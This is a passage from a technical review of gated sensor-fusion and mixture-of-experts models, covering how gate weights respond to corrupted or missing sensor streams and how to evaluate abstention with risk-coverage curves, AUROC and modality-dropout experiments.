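Weights learned from the task can be poor guides to sensor quality. NetGated, a 2017 network for steering a ground robot, computes one weight for the camera and one for the LiDAR in a layer that mixes features from both. Shim and Li (2018), in *Optimized Gated Deep Learning Architectures for Sensor Fusion*, extended NetGated to more streams and found that the stream with the largest weight sometimes wasn't the most important. They called this "inconsistency of fusion weights". They reasoned that each weight depends on a mixture of all the streams, so it needn't follow the condition of its own stream.

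Shim and Li tried giving one weight to each group of related signals, which leaves fewer weights to learn. They also tried multiplying each signal's own weight by its group's weight. Both versions beat NetGated at predicting a car's driving mode five seconds ahead from signals such as speed and engine revolutions. NetGated had the lowest training loss, so it seems to have overfitted.

A year later, Shim, Zhao and colleagues measured the inconsistency in *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning* (2019). They used nine channels of motion data from a phone to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. In each corrupted example, they replaced eight randomly chosen channels with noise. They then compared the weights NetGated gave one acceleration channel when it was noise and when it was the only clean channel. NetGated often gave the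 channel a weight of around 0.4 when it was noise and a low weight when it was clean. The training data contained the same kind of noise, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the failure.

Their remedy, ARGate, gives every channel its own predictor during training. If a channel's predictor does badly on an example, that channel gets a low target weight, and the loss penalises the gate for straying from the target:

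loss = main loss + α Σ wₖLₖ + β Σ (wₖ − targetₖ)²

Here wₖ is channel k's gate weight, Lₖ is the loss of its own predictor, and α and β set how much the extra terms count. The finished model doesn't need the extra predictors. In a version called ARGate+, the acceleration channel got a weight between about 0.06 and 0.1 when it was noise, and mostly between 0.33 and 0.45 when it was the only clean channel. The gate clearly responded, but even then more than half of the total weight went to eight channels of noise.

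A later version, ARGate-L, learns to turn the predictors' losses into target weights. The table gives its percentage accuracy on the phone data and on a second task, identifying drivers from 15 car signals.

| Test | No gate | NetGated | ARGate-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, 8 of 9 channels noisy, chosen at random | 62.06 | 62.90 | 69.63 |
| Drivers, 10 of 15 channels noisy, chosen at random | 65.36 | 62.21 | 73.85 |
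| Drivers, the same channels noisy every time | 79.48 | 81.46 | 87.73 |

On the driver data, NetGated did worse than the network without a gate in all six tests with randomly chosen noisy channels, but better in both tests where the same channels were always noisy. Handling a fixed set of noisy channels takes little more than static weights, which the gate can learn from average error. The gate has to assess each input separately when the noisy channels change, and the ordinary training signal wasn't enough to teach it that here.

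Shim and colleagues also trained models on phone data with one or two noisy channels and tested them with three to eight. ARGate-L reached 77.16%, compared with 72.75% for NetGated and 72.91% for the model without a gate. ARGate-L therefore still did better than both when more channels were noisy than in training, although the noise was of the same artificial kind.

### Thermal images that added little

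Kang's *Asymmetry-Aware Routing for Industrial Multimodal Monitoring* (December 2025) tested what gates do when one stream carries very little information from the start. The data were 13,121 samples from overhead hoists and automated guided vehicles, each with a thermal image and a short series of readings from eight sensors measuring temperature, airborne particles and electric current. The task was to classify the equipment's state as normal, attention, warning or hazardous.

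Kang used macro F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms in each class and averages the classes. A random forest (a large collection of decision trees) scored 93.2 and a neural network 91.2 on the sensor data alone. A neural network scored about 30 on the thermal images alone. Three larger image networks, one with 85.6 million parameters, did no better, so the images seem to have limited the score.

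Kang then trained ten methods of combining the two streams, five times each. All ten scored below the random forest. Kang reports an average weight for the thermal stream in six of them:

| Method | Thermal weight | F1 | F1 with the thermal image set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective routing | 0.16 | 91.9 | 90.6 |
| TFN | 0.48 | 91.7 | 84.0 |
| LMF | 0.54 | 91.4 | 89.7 |
| OLM | 0.55 | 90.3 | 79.8 |
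| CGGM | 0.49 | 89.4 | 80.6 |
| Gated fusion | 0.44 | 89.1 | 78.8 |

Gated fusion, which mixes features with an ordinary softmax gate, gave 44% of its weight to the image stream, which could barely classify anything. It scored about the same as joining the two sets of features without a gate (89.2). Selective routing, which computes a sigmoid weight for each stream and divides by the sum, gave the images only 16%. It had the highest score of the ten, but barely beat the neural network that used sensors alone.

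The other weights are harder to interpret. TFN and LMF multiply the streams' features together. OLM and CGGM are designed to balance how fast the streams learn, and their "weights" are scaling factors from the last round of training. The finding that five of six methods gave the thermal stream 44–55% of the weight therefore combines several different quantities. Only gated fusion and selective routing are clearly gates in the usual sense.

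A second dataset provides more evidence against reading gate weights as quality scores. On a chain conveyor with microphones and vibration sensors, audio alone scored 93.1 and vibration alone 98.3. The softmax gate gave audio 43% of its weight, almost the same share as it gave the thermal images in the first dataset, although the audio was far more informative. The nearly even split did no harm here, and gated fusion scored 99.8, higher than either sensor type alone.

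The gradient formula suggests one reason for the high thermal weight. Once the sensor branch fits the training data, the shared error is close to zero, and so is the gradient that would lower the thermal weight. A gate can still drop a useless stream in some conditions. In another test, Kang paired 32 real vibration features with 32 features of random noise and reports a "gate bias" of 1.00. The bias can't exceed 0.5 by the paper's definition, but the figure probably means one group received all the weight.

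Kang's main aim was a procedure for deciding whether to combine two streams. Under this procedure, the streams should be processed separately if one is much more informative than the other and zeroing a stream improves the score. Zeroing the thermal images lowered the score in all ten models, so the hoist data didn't meet the second condition, although Kang concludes that they satisfy the rule. The lower scores don't prove that the images were useful, because a network that has always received images may fail when they suddenly turn to zeros. The paper's text and algorithm define the change in F1 with opposite signs, but both require an improvement.

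Kang also blurred the thermal images, reduced their resolution, added noise to them or removed them, and retrained every method at each level of degradation. The scores stayed within about one point. This shows that training can adapt to a thermal stream that is always poor, but the experiment didn't test how a trained gate would respond if the thermal camera began to fail during use.

### Filtering noise without detecting it

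A mixture of experts can also resist noise without its gate assessing input quality. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026), in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, analysed inputs made of several blocks of features, where only one block matters for each example and noise affects every block equally. An ordinary "dense" model uses all the blocks, including the noise in the irrelevant ones. A sparse mixture sends the example to one expert, which uses only the relevant block.

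In a small case, there are four equally common blocks of one feature each. The relevant feature has a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and the right answer is the feature's noiseless value. By the paper's formulas, the best linear dense model has a mean squared error of

0.25/(0.25 × 1 + 0.25) = 0.5

while the best linear sparse mixture has

0.25/(1 + 0.25) = 0.2

The first 0.25 in the dense model's denominator is the chance that a given block is relevant. The dense model has to shrink its reliance on every feature because each is irrelevant three quarters of the time. The router in the sparse mixture only has to identify which block carries the signal. It doesn't need to detect a fault, and no particular block is faulty.

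Experiments with real networks mostly agree. Sun and colleagues compared two image classifiers, a sparse mixture and a dense network, on photographs with added noise. The two had almost the same accuracy on clean images, 84.82% for the mixture and 84.33% for the dense network, but at the highest noise level the mixture scored 59.65% and the dense network 46.57%. The mixture also received images at a higher resolution, so sparse routing may not account for the whole gap. In tests on a language model's internal features, a mixture lost less accuracy to strong noise than three dense alternatives on three text datasets, but more than all three on a fourth.

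The theory assumes that the router almost always picks the right expert, and a failing sensor could break that assumption. If an irrelevant block contains a disturbance that looks like a strong signal, the router may send the example to that block's expert, which then predicts from the wrong data alone. Sun and colleagues show that the sparse mixture can lose its advantage in this case, and that a dense model may handle the disturbance better because it still uses the relevant block.

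## How is a gate's refusal tested?

A common way to test a gate is to corrupt one stream and see whether the model stays accurate. If it does, the gate may have refused the bad data, but it is also possible that the corruption was harmless, that the model never relied on that stream, or that the network filtered out the noise without detecting a fault, as in the sparse mixtures that Sun and colleagues analysed.

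Palo and colleagues' hospital results show that accuracy alone is weak evidence that a gate works. Their gated model's AUROC for detecting enlarged hearts was 0.7583 on clean data and averaged 0.7590 across corruptions that ranged from slightly blurred X-rays to random numbers in place of laboratory results. A product of experts without reliability weights, and therefore without a gate, withstood the same corruptions, going from 0.7207 to 0.7220. For predicting death within 48 hours, the corruptions lowered AUROC by 0.014 with the weights and 0.013 without them.

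A sounder test takes six steps.

### Step 1: check that the fault does harm

Before testing the gate, an experimenter should corrupt an input stream and run a model that uses only that stream. If the model's error doesn't rise, the stream is still good enough for the task, and a gate that keeps giving it weight is working correctly.

Krishnan and Janakiraman's heart-rate study included models that used only one sensor. The model that used only the optical pulse sensor had an average error of 1.49 beats per minute on clean data and 1.92 when that sensor was noisy. The ECG-only model had an error of 1.86 on clean data and 1.52 when the ECG was noisy, but the clean figure comes from only about 18 windows, so the improvement is probably chance. The noise was visible in the ECG, and a signal-quality index fell from 0.988 to 0.946 at the worst level, but the noise didn't make the heart rate harder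 to estimate.

Severity settings are no substitute for this check, because two faults with the same setting can remove very different amounts of information. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) presents MuViS-C, a benchmark that applies ten kinds of fault to one sensor channel at a time, at 20 severities. A bias of severity 0.05 shifts the readings by 0.15 standard deviations, which hardly matters, but a "hard fault" of the same severity freezes the channel at 0.15 standard deviations above its average, which destroys all its information.

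MuViS-C also records the lowest severity at which a model does no better than always guessing the average of the training data. This is a natural reference point for refusal, because a prediction no better than that guess is rarely worth giving. All six model types that Brandt and colleagues compared reached that point under at least one fault.

The rest of the model also affects whether a damaged stream is worth using. *ReSUL* (Wang and Qin, 2026) labels street scenes using a colour camera and a thermal camera. Its score, out of 100, measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. Shifting the thermal image sideways by 16% of its width and vertically by 8% of its height lowered the score of a network trained on clean images from 57.44 to 37.81. The same network scored 52.15 with no thermal image, so refusing the shifted one would have been better. The paper's full system,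 which can realign the thermal image before using it, scored 54.58 with the shifted image and 53.75 with none.

Wang and Qin measure a sensor's value directly, region by region:

benefit of excluding a sensor = error with all sensors − error without that sensor

If the error in one part of the image is 0.30 with the thermal camera and 0.20 without it, excluding the camera reduces the error by 0.10. Experimenters can then check whether the gate excludes the camera when that reduces the error and keeps it when excluding it would increase the error, instead of comparing the gate's decisions with their record of which images had faults.

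Wang and Qin trained their router to predict the benefit, but it identified only 30% of the regions where excluding the colour camera would have helped, and 88% of those where keeping it helped. A simple rule that compared the entropy of the predictions with and without the camera identified 40% and 89%. The complete system still had the highest average score in 10 of 11 test conditions. It blends predictions instead of making yes-or-no decisions, so it can score well even when it misses most of the useful exclusions.

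### Step 2: keep some faults out of training

If a gate is trained and tested on inputs with blocks of zeros, success shows only that it can detect a fault it was trained on. *CHASE* (2026), a study of models that can decline ambiguous cases, trains on one source of ambiguity and tests on another, then swaps the two.

It isn't always obvious which faults are new to a model. In *Reliability-Gated Fusion of Consumer Head and Foot IMUs for Lower-Body 3D Pose*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use motion sensors in an earbud and two insoles to estimate how a person's legs are moving. They corrupt the foot data with a constant orientation bias, slow drift or short dropouts, and they list drift and dropout as test-only faults. But the simulated pretraining data included all three faults, along with labels for the gate that marked what was corrupted.

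A separate check included some faults that were absent from training. With random noise in the accelerometers, the gated model's error was 143 mm, compared with 118 mm for the model without a gate. The gate kept relying on the acceleration data, probably because in training those data had been bad only during dropouts.

### Step 3: record the gate weights

The weights show whether and when the gate reacted to the fault. In the pose study, the weight of the foot-acceleration data averaged 0.08 during dropouts and 1.00 otherwise. *CAP* (2026), a study of optical pulse signals, sorts recordings into four bands by signal quality and reports the average gate weight in each. The weight of the model's broad pretrained features, as opposed to fine details of the waveform, rises modestly from 0.43 in the best band to 0.61 in the worst.

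A test of refusal also needs the gate's weights on clean data, because a weight that is low during a fault may have been low before it. One of the pose model's orientation weights was 0.41 when Guo and colleagues added a small bias to the data and 0.44 when they added a large one. The gate had learned to down-weight orientation data in general and wasn't detecting the bias. The weights also didn't measure how biased a sensor was. The insoles had built-in biases of about 34 and 35 degrees, but the orientation weights on clean data were 0.41 for the left foot and 0.15 for the right.

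### Step 4: compare the gate with simpler and better-informed rivals

A gate should beat static weights, since otherwise recomputing them for every input is pointless. It should also beat a model trained only on the healthy stream, or the user would be better off unplugging the faulty sensor. A third comparison, with a gate that receives the true fault labels, shows how much the results could improve with better fault detection. The pose study includes versions of all three comparisons, and the table gives average errors in millimetres.

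| Model | Clean | Bias | Drift | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 86.6 | 100.5 | 87.6 | 94.1 |
| Static weights, one per sensor | 83.7 | 93.3 | 83.8 | 85.4 |
| Gate with one weight per sensor | 86.7 | 97.1 | 87.0 | 88.9 |
| Gate with separate weights for orientation and acceleration | 69.4 | 77.8 | 69.6 | 72.8 |
| True fault labels in place of the gate | – | 132.9 | 141.1 | 97.9 |

The gate with one weight per sensor beat the ungated model under all three faults, but static weights did better still. Using only the head sensor, which gave an error of 79.0 mm, would also have been better than using this gate. The gate would have looked successful if it had been compared only with the ungated model.

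The gate with separate weights for orientation and acceleration performs much better than both static weights and the head-only model. The comparison with static weights isn't quite fair, because the static model had only one weight per sensor. The main comparison doesn't include a model with static weights for each kind of data, which would be the closest match to this gate.

The true labels gave the worst results of all (last row) because Guo and colleagues used them to block both feet for whole recordings, while the network had trained only with short dropouts. This kind of control is useful only if the network has trained with the same blocking.

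A gate should also be compared with models that use the same architecture. A model that used the head sensor and foot acceleration, but not foot orientation, had an error of 66.6 mm in a simple network and 83.4 mm in the network built for gating. The simple version beat the best gate, while the other version lost to it. Tests should also make each input stream fail in turn. When the head sensor dropped out instead of the foot sensors, the simple version's error rose to 92.9 mm, while the gate's was 79.3 mm.

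### Step 5: keep missing and degraded streams apart

Researchers often report the correlation between a stream's quality and its weight. If they pool missing and degraded streams, a gate that can't measure quality at all may get an almost perfect correlation.

Suppose a gate weights two sensors at 0.5 each whenever both are delivering data, however noisy, and gives all the weight to the other when one is missing. In 80 of 100 test windows, both sensors work and their quality scores differ by only 0.04, with each sensor scoring higher equally often. In ten windows the first sensor is missing, and its quality score is 0.8 lower than the second's. In the last ten the second sensor is missing, and its score is 0.8 lower than the first's. The correlation between the difference in quality and the first sensor's weight is 0.995, and all of it comes from the 20 windows with a missing sensor.

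Similarly, in the heart-rate study, the correlation dropped from about 0.7 to between 0.10 and 0.24 when Krishnan and Janakiraman left out the missing-sensor windows. *MuteBench* (2026), a benchmark of nine medical datasets, tests gaps within a stream separately from streams that are missing altogether.

### Step 6: count training runs, not windows

Two copies of the same network can learn quite different gates because they start from different random numbers. Krishnan and Janakiraman therefore trained every model five times. They tested each copy on the same 324 windows, which gives 1,620 results per model. These results aren't independent, because all the results from one copy depend on how that training run turned out. The proper comparison is between five averages for one model, one per copy, and five for another.

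With only five runs, even a model that wins every time does not reach significance at the 0.05 level, because the exact test gives a p-value of 2/2⁵, or 0.0625. No difference was significant after correction for the 21 comparisons made. That correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/21, or about 0.0024, so a model would have needed to win ten runs out of ten, which gives a p-value of 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002.

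Recordings can also depend on one another. Guo and colleagues' 35 recordings are five repeats of each of seven exercise routines, so they also analyzed the results with each routine as one unit. The better gate outperformed the ungated model on all seven routines under every fault (p = 0.016). But all the recordings come from one person, so more training runs can't show whether the result holds for anyone else.

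### SensorFault-Bench

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, May 2026) defines eight sensor faults that experimenters can use instead of inventing their own. Its benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, applies them to four real datasets: air quality in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer, and traffic on Californian freeways. The models receive 96 hours of readings and forecast the next 6 or 96 hours. The benchmark corrupts only the input readings, so the values to be forecast stay the same.

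| Fault | Effect on the readings | At full severity |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | They move away from the true values | By 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | Their swings shrink | To a quarter of the true size |
| Noise | Random errors appear | With a standard deviation of 1 |
| Spike | One false jump appears in each affected channel | Of 7.5 standard deviations |
| Time stretch | Part of the record runs too slowly | By a factor of 5 |
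| Time compression | Part of the record runs too fast, then the last value repeats | By a factor of 10 |
| Stuck sensor | One reading repeats | For the whole record |
| Missing data | All channels stop at once | For half the record |

The benchmark draws a random severity for each test window. For every fault except missing data, a higher severity also affects more channels, up to half of those eligible. The benchmark provides seven other kinds of fault for training only, so that a model can be trained on faults without using the ones in the test.

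The main score is the worst degradation over the eight faults, where

degradation = mean squared error with the fault / mean squared error on clean data

A model can have a low ratio and still forecast badly. On the traffic data, a forecast that repeats the previous day has a clean error of 1.270 and a worst-fault error of 1.537, so its ratio is only 1.21. Its clean error is much higher than that of PatchTST, a neural network, which is 0.453. Windmann and colleagues therefore report the clean error and the worst-fault error next to the ratio.

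The main finding is that accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to robustness. PatchTST was the most accurate of the seven forecasters on clean traffic data, but it degraded more than all the others except Chronos-2, a large pretrained model used without further training. On the turbine data, two networks were slightly more accurate than a third on clean readings but less accurate under faults.

The most harmful faults differed between datasets. Noise harmed the air-quality and turbine forecasts most, while stuck or missing readings were worst for the other two. The forecasting target explains some of this difference. When the task on the transformer data changed from forecasting all seven channels over 96 hours to forecasting oil temperature alone, every model's worst fault changed from stuck or missing readings to corrupted values.

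No remedy helped consistently on every dataset. Adversarial training, which trains a model on small input changes chosen to do the most harm, reduced degradation on the air-quality and turbine data but increased it on the traffic data. Training on the seven practice faults consistently helped on the traffic data, but it helped in some training runs and hurt in others on the air-quality and turbine data.

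SensorFault-Bench tests forecasters and has no score for gate weights or refusals. It simulates faults one at a time, and Windmann and colleagues warn that a good score can't certify that a system is safe. But a researcher could apply the same eight faults to a gated model and record the gate weights.

### Risk and coverage

When a model can abstain, its average accuracy over all inputs is no longer enough. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) uses the two standard measures:

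coverage = answers given / all inputs

risk = wrong answers given / answers given

Suppose a heart monitor processes 1,000 windows, 100 of them corrupted. It gets 2% of the clean windows wrong and 40% of the corrupted ones, so it makes 18 + 40 = 58 errors, or 5.8%. Its gate flags 95% of the corrupted windows and, by mistake, 4% of the clean ones, which comes to 95 + 36 = 131 windows. If the monitor refuses all of these, it answers 869, a coverage of 87%. About 17 errors remain on clean windows and 2 on corrupted ones, so the risk is 2.2%. (This assumes that flagged windows are no harder than unflagged ones of the same kind.)

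Refusing 131 windows at random would have left the risk at 5.8%, so the flags are clearly useful. But the refusals discard 92 correct predictions to prevent about 39 errors, so under Chow's rule they are worthwhile only if a refusal is less than about 0.3 times as bad as an error.

Those figures describe one threshold. A stricter one would refuse more windows and usually lower the risk. Plotting the risk at every coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, which allows a fair comparison between two models that refuse different shares of their inputs. The far left of the curve is unreliable because the risk there is calculated from only a few answers. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* advises against interpreting that part when it is based on fewer than 50 answers.

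Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains as the average risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage. For example, if five predictions, ranked from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the risks after one to five answers are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.20. If the first error moves to the top of the ranking, the average rises to 0.50, because the only answer at the lowest coverage is then wrong, which makes the risk there 100%.

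*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises this sensitivity and proposes dividing the number of errors by the total number of inputs instead of the number answered. In the example, the average then rises only from 0.16 to 0.24.

### When faults are rare

AUROC can also measure fault detection separately from the final prediction. With a score such as one minus the stream's gate weight, AUROC is the chance that a random corrupted window scores higher than a random clean one. It doesn't depend on how common faults are, which is convenient for comparing gates but hides a practical problem. The table illustrates this problem by applying the same monitor and flags to two settings.

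| | 1 window in 10 corrupted | 1 window in 1,000 corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are real | 73% | 2.3% |
| Coverage after refusing flagged windows | 86.9% | 95.9% |
| Error rate with no refusals | 5.8% | 2.04% |
| Risk after refusing flagged windows | 2.2% | 2.00% |

If one window in 1,000 is corrupted, the gate flags 95 corrupted windows and 3,996 clean ones out of 100,000. The monitor withholds 4% of its predictions and hardly becomes more accurate. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 4% to about 0.1%.

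The same arithmetic applies to good published results. In the pose study, the foot-acceleration gates detected dropouts with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.999 and caught more than 99% of the affected frames, with false-alarm rates of 2% to 6%. Dropouts made up about 11% of the frames, so between 67% and 86% of the flags would be correct. If dropouts affected one frame per 1,000, between 2% and 5% of the flags would be correct.

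The threshold also needs to be chosen carefully. To compare language models' refusals, *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) sets each method's threshold so that all methods answer the same share of clean questions, then counts how many corrupted questions each still answers. The same approach would suit sensor gates. A threshold may give different coverage once conditions change, so *CHASE* reports the coverage each model achieved on the new data.

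### Few studies of gates measure abstention

Five studies tested gated models with corrupted or missing sensor data: Kang; Krishnan and Janakiraman; Palo and colleagues; Guo and colleagues; and Wang and Qin. None of them measures abstention. The models make a prediction for every input, and the results are averages over all the predictions.

*Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) describes a gated system that can abstain. It tracks drones with several sensors and drops a sensor when its uncertainty rises above a threshold. The sensor comes back only when its uncertainty falls below a second, lower threshold, which keeps it from switching on and off repeatedly. At least one sensor always stays active. If the combined estimate is still too uncertain, the tracker stops relying on new detections and follows the path predicted by its motion model.

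A test of abstention needs some inputs that the model should refuse and some damaged ones that it should answer. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) creates both by replacing the picture, sound or text in an example with unrelated material. When all three were replaced, human annotators judged that abstaining was right in about 98% of cases. When two were replaced, they judged it right in at most 4%, because the remaining one usually contained the answer. A model that refused whenever it detected corruption would therefore do badly on this benchmark.

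Coverage should also be reported separately for each fault. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) does this for RouteCert, a system that chooses which data to acquire and abstains if it can't guarantee a low enough error rate. On a set of video clips with sound and text, RouteCert answered 99% of cases when nothing was missing, about 35% when the sound or the picture was missing, and none when the text was missing.

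## Do gates cut off sensors that have failed completely?

A complete loss of input from a sensor is the easiest fault for a gated model to handle, especially when the system already has a record of it. For example, a hospital's records show which scans a patient has had, and a car's computer can register that a camera has disconnected. The gate then doesn't have to detect the missing input, and a simple rule can remove that sensor's expert from the blend.

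*SimMLM* (Li, Chen and Han, 2025) uses such a rule, known as masking. The gate computes a score for each expert as usual, and the program then sets the score of each missing stream's expert to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is 0, softmax gives that expert a weight of exactly zero, and the other weights still sum to one.

Suppose three experts have scores of 1, 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. If the second stream is missing, the weights become 0.73, 0 and 0.27. Because the second weight is exactly zero, the missing stream's expert can't affect the answer, whatever it predicts. In SimMLM the other two scores may also change, because the gate receives zeros in place of the missing data. If all three streams are missing, the formula divides zero by zero, so the program has to handle that case separately. Abstaining would be a natural response.

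Li and colleagues tested SimMLM on outlining brain tumours from four types of MRI scan, using all 15 combinations of available scans. They measured how well the predicted outline overlapped the true one with the Dice score, here given out of 100. For one part of the tumour, the score was 80.4 with all four scans, 55.8 without the contrast-enhanced scan, and 78.6 with only that scan. Giving a missing scan a weight of zero prevents it from harming the prediction but doesn't replace the lost information.

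SimMLM's training also includes a penalty for getting worse when more scans are available:

penalty = max(0, loss with more scans − loss with fewer scans)

Even with this penalty, removing scans improved the outline of the tumour's core in 28% of comparisons, against 31% without the penalty. So a healthy stream can still make the result worse. The average Dice scores were slightly higher than those of MoMKE, an earlier mixture of experts for missing data. But these results don't show that a gate can detect a missing scan, because the program already has that information.

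### Failures that nothing reports

A LiDAR can also fail silently, by staying connected and sending empty scans. If no other part of the system flags the fault, the gate has to recognise it from the data. Park, Kim and colleagues built a gate that does this for MoME, the car-mounted detector they present in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025). MoME works in four steps:

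1. One network turns the LiDAR points into a map of features seen from above, and another extracts features from six camera images.
2. The detector starts with a fixed set of "object queries". Each query is a list of numbers tied to a point in space, and it ends up as one detected object or none.
3. For each query, a router takes in only the features near that point, using a 5 × 5 window of the LiDAR map and a 15 × 15 window of the camera features. It then computes three probabilities with softmax.
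4. The query goes to whichever of three decoders has the highest probability. One decoder uses only the camera, one uses only the LiDAR, and one uses both.

This is hard routing, so once a query goes to the camera decoder, the LiDAR features no longer affect it. The three decoders appear to share one set of weights and to differ only in the features they receive.

Park and colleagues trained the decoders first, on intact data, with every query going through all three. They then froze the decoders and trained the router alone. In a third of the examples they removed the LiDAR data, in a third they removed the camera images, and in the rest they left both in place. The right choice was the camera decoder when the LiDAR was gone, the LiDAR decoder when the cameras were gone, and otherwise the decoder that uses both. The loss for each query was

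loss = −log(probability of the right decoder)

which is 0.51 for a probability of 0.6 and 0.05 for a probability of 0.95. The router therefore doesn't learn from the error in the final detections, as most gates do. It learns from labels to recognise which sensor is missing, and it needs no labels once training is over.

Choosing the most confident decoder failed badly. Park and colleagues measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which is average precision averaged over ten kinds of object. On intact data, picking decoders by confidence gave an mAP of 33.4, compared with 70.3 for a single decoder using both sensors. The decoders' confidence scores were on different scales, so comparing them was meaningless.

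The trained router sent nearly all queries to the right place when a whole sensor was gone:

| Condition | Both sensors | LiDAR only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact data | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| LiDAR removed | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| Cameras removed | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| LiDAR limited to the front 120° | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Simulated mud on the cameras | 81% | 15% | 4% |

This is the clearest evidence so far that a gate can cut off a failed sensor without an explicit failure signal. The fourth row is also encouraging because the router sent 62% of queries to the camera decoder when the LiDAR was limited to 120°, which left two thirds of the surroundings without LiDAR data.

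### Does cutting the sensor off improve the detections?

Park and colleagues compared MoME with other camera-LiDAR detectors on nuScenes, a large set of driving recordings. In the table, SparseFusion is an accurate detector without special protection against sensor failures, while UniBEV and CMT were designed to withstand them. CMT is also the single-decoder model that MoME builds on. All figures are mAP.

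| Condition | SparseFusion | UniBEV | CMT | MoME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact data | 71.0 | 64.2 | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| LiDAR removed | 0.0 | 35.0 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| LiDAR cut from 32 beams to 4 | 49.8 | 45.1 | 54.9 | 55.0 |
| LiDAR limited to the front 120° | 24.0 | 35.9 | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| Cameras removed | 59.7 | 58.2 | 61.7 | 63.6 |
| Simulated mud on the cameras | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.0 | 65.6 |

SparseFusion is almost as accurate as MoME on intact data, but it scores zero without LiDAR, even with all six cameras working. MoME and CMT both do far better, though CMT has no router. CMT's training includes examples with a missing sensor, which seems to explain most of the gap between SparseFusion and MoME. MoME's router and separate decoders add 4.2 points when the LiDAR is missing and 6.7 when its view is limited, but only 0.1 when it has four beams. Another robust detector, MetaBEV, equals MoME's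 score of 63.6 when the cameras are missing, and SparseFusion scores higher than MoME when the cameras are muddy.

The supplement to *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* compares the final router with three simpler ones that don't restrict attention to a window around each query. With the LiDAR removed, all three scored 42.3, and the final router scored 42.5. A complete loss is evidently so easy to recognise that the router's design hardly matters. With the LiDAR limited to 120°, the simpler routers scored 25.7, 32.1 and 44.2, compared with 50.6 for the final one. Two of them did worse than CMT, which has no router and scored 43.9.

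### A gate that shifts only part of the way

MoME's router learned from fault labels, but a gate can also learn to handle a missing sensor from the detection error alone. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) showed this with a system called Grace-BEV, which has two experts that place camera features on a map of the surroundings. One uses LiDAR to work out distances, and the other estimates them from the images.

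The gate gave the LiDAR-guided expert an average weight of 0.81 on intact data and still gave it almost half the weight (about 0.49) when the LiDAR was removed. Without LiDAR, the detector's mAP was 32.8, compared with 0.0 for the original detector and 32.6 for one that used only cameras. In practice, the system had stopped depending on the LiDAR, despite the weight its gate still gave the LiDAR-guided expert.

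This is partly because Grace-BEV has more than one gate. After the first gate blends the two experts, another network rescales individual features, including the raw LiDAR features. Zhang and colleagues warn that the first gate's weight isn't a calibrated measure of the sensor's reliability.

They also replaced the learned weight with fixed ones. Without LiDAR, a weight of 0 on the LiDAR-guided expert gave an mAP of 31.6, a weight of 0.5 gave 24.1, and a weight of 1 gave 0.0. It is unclear why the learned weight gave an mAP nearly nine points higher than a fixed 0.5. The gate's only input is a summary of the LiDAR features, which should be the same for every frame when the scans are empty, so the learned weight should be about 0.49 every time.

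### Training with randomly dropped streams

SimMLM, MoME and Grace-BEV all rely on the same training method, in which a program randomly removes streams from some of the examples. This is often called modality dropout. Zhang and colleagues varied how often each sensor was missing, while keeping both sensors in half of the examples:

| Training examples without LiDAR | Training examples without cameras | mAP, intact data | mAP, LiDAR removed | mAP, cameras removed |
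|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67.8 | 5.2 | 60.8 |
| 10% | 40% | 68.0 | 22.1 | 62.7 |
| 25% | 25% | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| 40% | 10% | 68.1 | 31.5 | 53.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 67.5 | 32.0 | 34.8 |

The architecture is the same in every row, including the gate and the image-only expert. Without practice at losing the LiDAR, it scored only 5.2 when the LiDAR disappeared. But random removal wasn't enough by itself either. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to the original detector, the score without LiDAR rose only from 0.0 to 12.1, and the score on intact data fell from 66.9 to 56.1. Adding the gate brought these to 28.5 and 67.2, and the feature-rescaling network brought the first to 32.8. (The order of training also matters, since the camera expert has to be a competent fallback.)

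Randomly removing input streams during training can lower accuracy on intact data, because the training then includes harder examples. *AffectVerse* (2026) measured this trade-off in emotion recognition. Without removal, the model's score dropped 5.12 percentage points when streams were missing. Removing streams with a probability of 0.30 reduced that drop to 0.66 points but lowered the score on complete data by 1.95 points. A probability of 0.15 lowered the score on complete data by only 0.57 points and closed 63% of the gap.

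Removing sensors during training doesn't always hurt performance on complete data. In *PULSE* (2026), a study of everyday activities recorded with body sensors, a removal rate of 0.3 raised the F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.056 when motion capture was missing. The score on complete data also rose slightly, though the increase could be due to chance. But a model trained this way can still depend heavily on one sensor. *MambaFusion* (2026), a car detector trained with a removal rate of 0.15, kept 85% of its mAP without cameras but only 67% without LiDAR.

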